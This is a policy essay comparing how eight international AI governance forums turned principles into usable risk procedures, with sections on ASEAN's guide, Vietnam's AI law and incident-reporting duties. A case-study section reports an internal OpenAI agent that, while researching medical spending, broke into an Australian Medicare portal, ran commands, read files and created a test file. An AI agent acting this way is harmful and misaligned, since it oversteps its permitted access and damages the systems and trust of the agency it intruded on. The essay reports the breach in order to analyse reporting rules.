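Users decide for themselves what a "high" probability is, so their ratings are as ambiguous as those in UNESCO's assessment. This matters more for a bank whose software sometimes delays a loan than for the hospital, whose system is high-risk whatever the probability rating because a patient could die.

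The template also sets no consequence for a bad answer. The hospital could write "no" when asked whether it will test the system on different demographic groups, and then install it anyway. ASEAN expects organisations to define their own thresholds for flagging errors after installation. The hospital could therefore enter its limit of five dangerous errors a year, but the template does not require a number.

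The question on costs and benefits is ambiguous too, because ASEAN doesn't specify whose costs count. A company could compare its savings on staff with the price of the software and leave out the harm to customers. It would still have to describe that harm two parts later in the template, but by then it might already have decided the project was worthwhile.

The template is still a procedure, the fourth of the five kinds of output, because it has named users, an ordered set of questions, and criteria for deciding on human control. It is much less useful for deciding whether to use the system at all. UNESCO's assessment is stricter on that point, since officials must first establish that AI is a proportionate solution.

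### The generative AI guide and the working group

The 2024 guide covers generative AI only in outline, listing six risks that include deepfakes, copyright infringement and models that reveal private training data. ASEAN launched a fuller guide to generative AI at its digital ministers' meeting in January 2025. *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025) describes the 2025 guide's recommendations as "policy-driven", which suggests that they are meant more for governments than for companies filling in a risk assessment template.

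In the later guide, ASEAN (2025) separates new or enhanced risks from "frontier and systemic risks", which it leaves for future consideration. The deferred risks include many that the International AI Safety Report concentrates on. Singapore's influence is visible again. The guide's sections on safety and alignment research and on AI for public good have almost the same titles as parts of Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI.

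In 2024 ASEAN also proposed a working group on AI governance, with representatives from each member state. The group would develop regional tools, advise on training and start-ups, connect researchers with ASEAN and recommend updates to the region's frameworks. The proposal had no budget, staff or start date. ASEAN suggested the guide on generative AI as the group's first project. The guide appeared within a year, but it is unclear whether the group wrote it.

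### The safety network in 2026

On 26 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help countries develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

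CADE reports that the leaders left digital ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and that Malaysia was to bring the ministers a formal proposal. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), had looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026.

Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported that the ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026 and that Malaysia's digital minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian government envisions hosting a permanent secretariat, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. But there seems to be no public budget or staff number for the network, and no public evidence that the office has opened.

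In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, warned in Manila that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and its announced priorities are wider use of AI and easier movement of data across borders, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). The network fits Malaysia's concerns better than it fits Singapore's current agenda, although Singapore has more experience writing the kind of tools the network would need.

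### Who uses the guide

The best available evidence of use is the six cases in the guide itself. Three come from Singapore: its education ministry, its government technology group and UCARE.AI, a company that predicts hospital bills. The others are the Indonesian transport and payments app Gojek, the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz and the accounting firm EY.

Some of these organisations have real procedures. Singapore's government lets its teams experiment freely with products that use large language models, but requires approval before they test a product on outside users and again before full release. Gojek checks that a new model's results vary by no more than a set amount before it uses the model to hand out discounts. Aboitiz assesses risk once before development and again before deployment.

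The six cases in ASEAN's guide were already there when ASEAN published it, so they can't show what the guide achieved. UCARE.AI aligned its practices with Singapore's national framework, and EY describes its own principles. None of the six describes a company that filled in the ASEAN template and changed its plans as a result. ASEAN proposed a larger collection of cases, which would be more useful if it included projects that companies had stopped.

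There seems to be no public count of completed templates. Companies don't have to submit them to anyone, so a regulator couldn't easily count them.

### Friendly to business

Critics of the guide often object to its relaxed approach to companies. Reuters called the draft a setback to the EU's push for harmonised rules. One Asia Lawyers (2026) point out that ASEAN, unlike the EU in its AI Act, does not ban any AI systems or specify which ones are high-risk. A company can therefore rate its own recruitment software as low-risk without contradicting any official list.

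ASEAN itself calls the guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies, which also cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could raise the region's GDP by 10–18% by 2030 (ASEAN, 2024). The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* makes a similar case, but adds that the region needs governance to deal with bias, privacy breaches and weak cybersecurity in order to get the full benefit.

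The drafters also had practical reasons for flexibility. They note in the guide that member countries differ in digital maturity, that content acceptable in one country may be unacceptable in another, and that a dedicated ethics board may be too much for a small company. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) describes the resulting guide as serving the region's own development interests without taking sides among the global powers.

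These are good reasons to make the guide voluntary, but they don't justify its vagueness as well. ASEAN could have recommended that a person always confirm a decision that might kill someone, or that a hospital test a system on elderly patients before installing it. Companies would still have been free to ignore the advice, and small clinics would have had less to work out for themselves.

The guide does not prevent members from passing stricter laws, and ASEAN states that national law takes precedence. Vietnam has since become the first country in the region with a comprehensive AI law, in force since 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems by the harm they can do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) traces this kind of law to the EU, so Vietnam's parliament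 may have taken more from the EU than from the ASEAN guide.

Two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked the country for an 18-month moratorium. The law already gives systems that were in use when it took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. A Hanoi hospital that was already using AI to rank patients therefore has until September 2027. It could use ASEAN's template to start gathering its records, but it would have to check the Vietnamese law to find out which records it needs.

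## Why some groups produced usable procedures and others did not

ASEAN's ten governments agreed on an AI risk assessment form, although they differ greatly and have little visible funding for the work. The G7 governments, which are richer and much more alike, agreed on a code but not on a common procedure. The table compares all eight forums by their most practical output.

| Forum | Mandate | Members | Secretariat and money | Who wrote the draft | Main output | Kind | Evidence of use |
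|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Study AI technologies, standards and uses (full terms unpublished) | Probably governments or national institutes | No common staff, no public budget | Not public | Leaders' Statement, 2025, not by the study group | Principles | A compliance study that counts activity |
| OECD | Practical guidance on its principles | Governments, advised by over 500 experts | Permanent staff, core budget and fees | OECD staff | Due diligence guidance, 2026 | Procedure | Complaints about AI, no count of companies |
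| G7 | Principles and a code for advanced AI | Governments | None of its own, OECD staff run the reports | Probably officials | Code, 2023, and questionnaire | Principles and classification | 44 organisations have reported |
| UN | Yearly "non-prescriptive" report | 40 independent specialists | 21 people, four donors | The specialists, with three drafters | Preliminary report, 2026 | Evidence assessment | Governments discussed it in Geneva |
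| UNESCO | Recommendation on ethics, then two tools | Independent experts, then governments | Permanent staff, outside donors | Experts for the Recommendation, staff for the readiness method | Ethical Impact Assessment, 2023 | Procedure | No count of completed assessments |
| Council of Europe | Treaty and assessment method | 46 governments | Permanent staff, drafting budget not public | Alan Turing Institute, then staff and governments | HUDERIA, 2024 | Procedure | Training exercises |
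| AI summits | Shared evidence and measurement | Independent writers, ten government institutes | 14 people for the safety report | The writers and the institutes | Safety report, testing guidance | Evidence assessment, plus steps that end at a score | Three joint tests by the institutes |
| ASEAN | Regional guide for organisations | Governments | Secretariat in Jakarta, no public AI budget | Singapore | Guide with risk template, 2024 | Procedure | Six cases that predate the guide |

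Four of the eight groups produced a procedure that a named user can follow from a risk to a decision. None produced the most demanding kind of output, which sets a limit or requires someone to report. There is little evidence of use for any of the groups, so the comparison can help explain why usable documents exist, but it can't show whether they prevent harm.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. Australia is among the countries best connected to the forums in the table. It is a member of the OECD and of the network of testing institutes, and it took part in the negotiations on the Council of Europe's treaty.

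Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally builds into its public models.

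OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords.

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
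|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff open the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
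| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Some accounts put the breach on 18 June, 84 days before the email. The difference is probably due to time zones, since early morning on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

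The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by his department, PM&C, found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government's procedures, which suited attacks by malicious hackers and did not help staff recognise a new kind of incident. That weakness probably explains some of the nine days between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office.

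### Would any forum's texts have required a report?

OpenAI would not have had to report the breach under any of the eight forums' texts. The table shows how close each one comes.

| Forum | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Content of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Nobody | None | None |
| OECD | Anyone, to a recipient each country chooses | None | 29 fields, seven of them mandatory |
| G7 | Developers, to no particular office | None | Not specified |
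| UN | Nobody, as the panel only assesses evidence | None | None |
| UNESCO | Nobody outside the body buying the system | None | A completed assessment, which the buyer may publish |
| Council of Europe | Each state decides | None | Each state decides, once the treaty is in force |
| AI summits | Nobody | None | None for incidents |
| ASEAN | No duty on anyone | None | Left to the company |

The G7's code comes closest to applying, because it is meant for developers like OpenAI, which has twice taken part in the G7's reporting system. Under the code, developers should work towards "responsible" reporting of incidents. But OpenAI could argue that an email after 83 days was responsible because it followed a careful investigation, and nothing in the code would disprove this.

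The OECD's due diligence guidance also covers developers, so someone could have complained to Australia's National Contact Point that OpenAI had not followed it. However, an earlier complaint there took about eight months from receipt to final statement, which is much too slow for a security warning.

UNESCO's assessment is for organisations that choose to use an AI system, but Services Australia hadn't bought the agent and didn't know it existed. A ministry could correctly assess every system it owns and still be exposed to one owned by someone else. HUDERIA has a similar gap, because it helps an organisation examine its own project. The Council of Europe's treaty would not have closed this gap in June, since it was not in force and generally leaves out research on systems not yet available for use.

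### Filling in the OECD's incident form

The OECD's format for incident reports, which OpenAI could have filled in, is the only text from the eight forums that specifies what a report should contain.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal |
| Description | While researching medical spending, the agent made the server carry out its instructions, read internal files and created a test file |
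| Link between the AI system and the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Security team at OpenAI, the agent's developer |
| Supporting material | Records of the agent's run, address of the affected page |
| Severity | Serious hazard |
| Type of harm | Economic, from the cost of investigation and repairs |
| Date and country (optional) | 19 June 2026, Australia |
| People affected (optional) | None known |
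| System and developer (optional) | Internal agent, OpenAI |

Severity is the hardest field to fill in because it requires deciding whether an event caused harm, which makes it an "incident", or only could have, which makes it a "hazard". OpenAI might choose "hazard" because it found no sign that the agent had seen personal data. Services Australia might choose "incident", arguing that the break-in harmed its property because staff had to investigate and repair it.

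If a country required reports only of "serious incidents", OpenAI could therefore have graded the breach below that threshold and not reported it. This is a good reason to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. A country could require reports of serious cases and offer a protected channel for the rest. The Australian review also recommends exploring legal protection for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

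The form would have improved OpenAI's email only a little, because the company had already described the break-in, identified the affected page and offered supporting evidence. Its main failures were sending the email late and to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The OECD leaves national governments to set the deadline and choose the recipient.

Perset and colleagues urged countries to adopt a common format before setting up their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly. Australia, which plans AI legislation for 2027, could still follow that advice.

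### The European duty to report

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code into baseline requirements for all general-purpose models and safety requirements for models that pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

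The deadlines depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The two days start when the developer becomes aware of the disruption, and it must file its first report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission has published a template for these reports.

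A five-day limit running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, 24 days before it actually wrote. Such a limit improves on anything the eight forums produced. But lawyers could argue about whether the breach was serious enough, whether an agent's attack on someone else's server counts as a "cybersecurity breach", and whether the duty covers a model that a company uses only internally. The report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which would then have had to alert Canberra.

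A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. The EU code partly addresses this too. Developers who sign it must set up and fund ways to track and document relevant information, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says this is because evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident. OpenAI's search through billions of old runs illustrates the problem.

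On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting. Information Age reports that the government plans a regulator that could punish companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Unless the law specifies a number of days, the meaning of "rapidly" would be as easy to dispute as that of the G7's "responsible".

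Independent experts led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter over nine months and several rounds of comments. Specialists can evidently help produce a text that sets deadlines and names a recipient when governments give them the right conditions. Five such conditions could explain why only four of the eight forums have a procedure.

### Testing five explanations

A forum fits an explanation if it has both the condition and a procedure, or neither.

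| Explanation | Fits | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate allows instructions | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe, ASEAN, UN, AI summits | G7, BRICS | |
| The forum has a permanent secretariat | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe, ASEAN, G7, BRICS, AI summits | UN | |
| A ready draft or model existed | OECD, Council of Europe, ASEAN, UN | G7 | UNESCO, BRICS, AI summits |
| Members broadly agree | OECD, Council of Europe, BRICS, UN, AI summits | G7, ASEAN, UNESCO | |
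| A user was waiting for the product | OECD, Council of Europe, G7, BRICS | | UNESCO, ASEAN, UN, AI summits |

To produce usable procedures, a group seems to need a mandate that allows it to give instructions, but such a mandate isn't enough. The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the International AI Safety Report doesn't prescribe it either. G7 and BRICS leaders, by contrast, could have given as many instructions as they liked.

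The explanation is also a little circular, since a group that is not allowed to write instructions will not produce any. A better question is why governments chose such a narrow mandate. At the UN, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel, and letting it prescribe policy would have made that dispute harder to settle. The mandate may therefore be partly a result of disagreement among members, which is another of the five explanations.

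In seven of the eight cases, groups with permanent secretariat staff produced usable procedures and groups without them did not. No other condition fit as many cases. A group with no staff has to find someone else to write and correct its documents.

A link between having staff and producing usable procedures doesn't prove that the staff made the difference. ASEAN has a secretariat, yet Singapore led the drafting. The G7 is a useful test because it gained staff partway through. From 2024, OECD staff designed and ran its reporting system, but they produced the questionnaire the G7 had asked for, not a procedure. The staff's assignment also seems to matter more than their number. The UN panel and the safety report each produced a long document with a secretariat of about 20 people or fewer.

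Starting from an existing text helped some groups produce usable procedures. ASEAN started from Singapore's national framework, and the Council of Europe from the Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal. The OECD based its guidance on six steps it had already used for multinational companies in general. In each case, governments could begin by discussing what to change, which is much easier than agreeing on a text from scratch.

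The G7 is the clearest exception. The United States, a G7 member, had published a full risk framework through NIST in January 2023, four months before the Hiroshima summit. G7 governments could have adapted it, so having a suitable text was not enough. A group also needed a government determined to make that text the common one, as Singapore evidently was.

BRICS may soon provide another test of whether the lack of a draft holds groups back. The Fudan University team proposed common guidelines for security assessment in July 2026. If members adopt something similar within a few years, the lack of a draft will look like a major reason for the delay. If they make no progress on it, other obstacles probably matter more.

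Agreement among similar members is the weakest of the five explanations. The G7 governments are close allies but have no procedure. ASEAN has one, even though its members include both one-party states and democracies. UNESCO's 193 governments adopted a Recommendation that called for an impact assessment, although Russia objected to the tools.

Agreement between governments matters more for setting risk limits than for setting the steps of a procedure. All four procedures leave users to decide how much risk is too much, so governments could accept the same form without agreeing on how many injured patients are acceptable. Disagreement may well explain why no forum has fixed a risk threshold, but it doesn't explain why some forums lack a procedure.

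A document is more likely to contain instructions if somebody needs them by a certain date. The OECD's contact points, which handle complaints about companies, need a standard to judge those companies against. States that join the Council of Europe's treaty will need some method for assessing risk. But the leading developers did not need a G7 procedure, because they could write their own.

The EU's code is the best example, although it comes from outside the eight forums. The AI Act created legal duties, and developers wanted to know how to meet them. The European Commission's drafting chairs expected to be writing for about five to 15 companies, so they could be much more specific than BRICS leaders, who were writing for countries in general. They could specify, for example, that a developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market.

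Almost any finished document names a user, so showing that the user was already waiting for it requires evidence from before drafting began, such as a request or a legal deadline. There is little such evidence for ASEAN's guide, which is for any organisation that uses traditional AI.

### Causes that occur together

Eight forums are too few to separate these explanations. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and eight forums can cover at most a quarter of them. The OECD and the Council of Europe have all five conditions, so neither can show which condition mattered.

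All four forums with a procedure have both a permanent secretariat and a mandate that allows instructions, and none of the other four has both. The UN has a secretariat but lacks the mandate, while the G7 and BRICS have the mandate but no staff of their own. However, this pattern was found after looking at the results, and with several conditions to choose from, some pair was likely to match by chance.

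The network of testing institutes further complicates the pattern. It has no permanent secretariat of its own, yet its members published step-by-step testing guidance in 2026. The steps stop before any decision about risk, so the guidance doesn't count as a full procedure here, but anyone using a looser standard would have to revise the pattern.

The forums also influence one another. OECD staff run the G7's reports, UNESCO uses categories from the OECD's classification, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Treating the eight forums as independent cases therefore exaggerates the evidence.

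Changes within one forum are more informative than differences between forums, because many of the forum's other features stay the same. UNESCO's members had much the same disagreements in 2023 as in 2021. In 2021 they negotiated more than 300 amendments and produced principles and a list of tasks. The job of developing the tools went to UNESCO itself, which published a procedure in 2023. This suggests that governments can get a usable text by agreeing on the task and then letting a smaller group write it.

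### Groups created for other reasons

Some governments may never have wanted a procedure. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), the political scientist Christina Boswell draws on immigration policy to argue that organisations use expertise to gain legitimacy and support positions they already hold, as well as to solve problems. A government under pressure over AI can quickly announce an expert group, and the announcement alone may give it most of what it needs.

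The BRICS study group fits this explanation quite well, because it was announced prominently and had published nothing three years later. However, slow officials and yearly changes of chair could also have produced that record. A group that existed only for show would probably not have appointed chairs and reported to a council in Pune, where it would get little public attention. The explanation fits HUDERIA poorly, because a list of 34 questions about risk factors brings politicians little publicity.

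The desire for influence is a different motive, and it can lead to better documents. If Singapore wants companies across Southeast Asia to manage AI as its own companies do, it has to give them something they can use. A vague declaration would bring Singapore attention without showing those companies what to do. Britain likewise gains influence by staffing the International AI Safety Report and coordinating the testing network. China could seek influence in a similar way through BRICS, but other members may resist a text that looks too Chinese.

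In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Peter Haas argues that uncertain governments turn to networks of specialists who share beliefs about causes and about what counts as good evidence. This helps explain why the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe all grade harm by nearly the same four factors, since risk managers already agree on the steps. The OECD's survey of 166 experts found that they don't agree on thresholds for advanced AI, so governments have no shared expert view to adopt on that question.

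Haas's argument doesn't explain the G7's case, because its governments had access to the same risk managers. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offer a more helpful explanation in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They treat precision and legal obligation as separate features of an agreement, and argue that governments often choose softer commitments to protect their sovereignty and cope with uncertainty. In October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, G7 governments had good reason to avoid rules that might soon look foolish, though that reason is weaker three years later.

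A more generous view is that different bodies should do different jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate models for international bodies, including one that builds expert consensus on risks and another that sets standards. The UN panel is close to the first model, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to set standards, provided that another body sets them. None of the eight forums has yet set standards for the most advanced systems.

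### Voluntary texts that become law

Defenders of weak texts reply that governments often turn them into law later. The EU, for example, used the OECD's definition of an AI system in the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) also wrote in draft guidance on incident reports that it seeks to align with the OECD's incident monitor and reporting format "wherever possible". A voluntary format may therefore influence how companies carry out a binding duty to report.

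The example is real but modest, because the EU took mostly vocabulary from the OECD and set its own deadlines and recipient. The guidance was also a draft, and it covers high-risk systems such as medical software. A separate duty applies to general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

Older expert bodies show that a voluntary text is easier to turn into law when it is precise. The UN's committee on the transport of dangerous goods, which ECOSOC oversees, publishes model regulations that are not binding. Governments have copied them into national and international rules because they set out classes of dangerous substances and tests for packaging in enough detail to copy. A lawmaker can make a text like this binding in one sentence, but would have to write most of the rules if the text were vague.

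This difference will matter to Australia's lawmakers in 2027. They could adopt the OECD's 29 fields almost unchanged, make the developer's name mandatory and specify an office that checks its email for reports more than once a day. The G7's code would give them a reason to require reports from developers, but they would have to look to Europe for a deadline in days.
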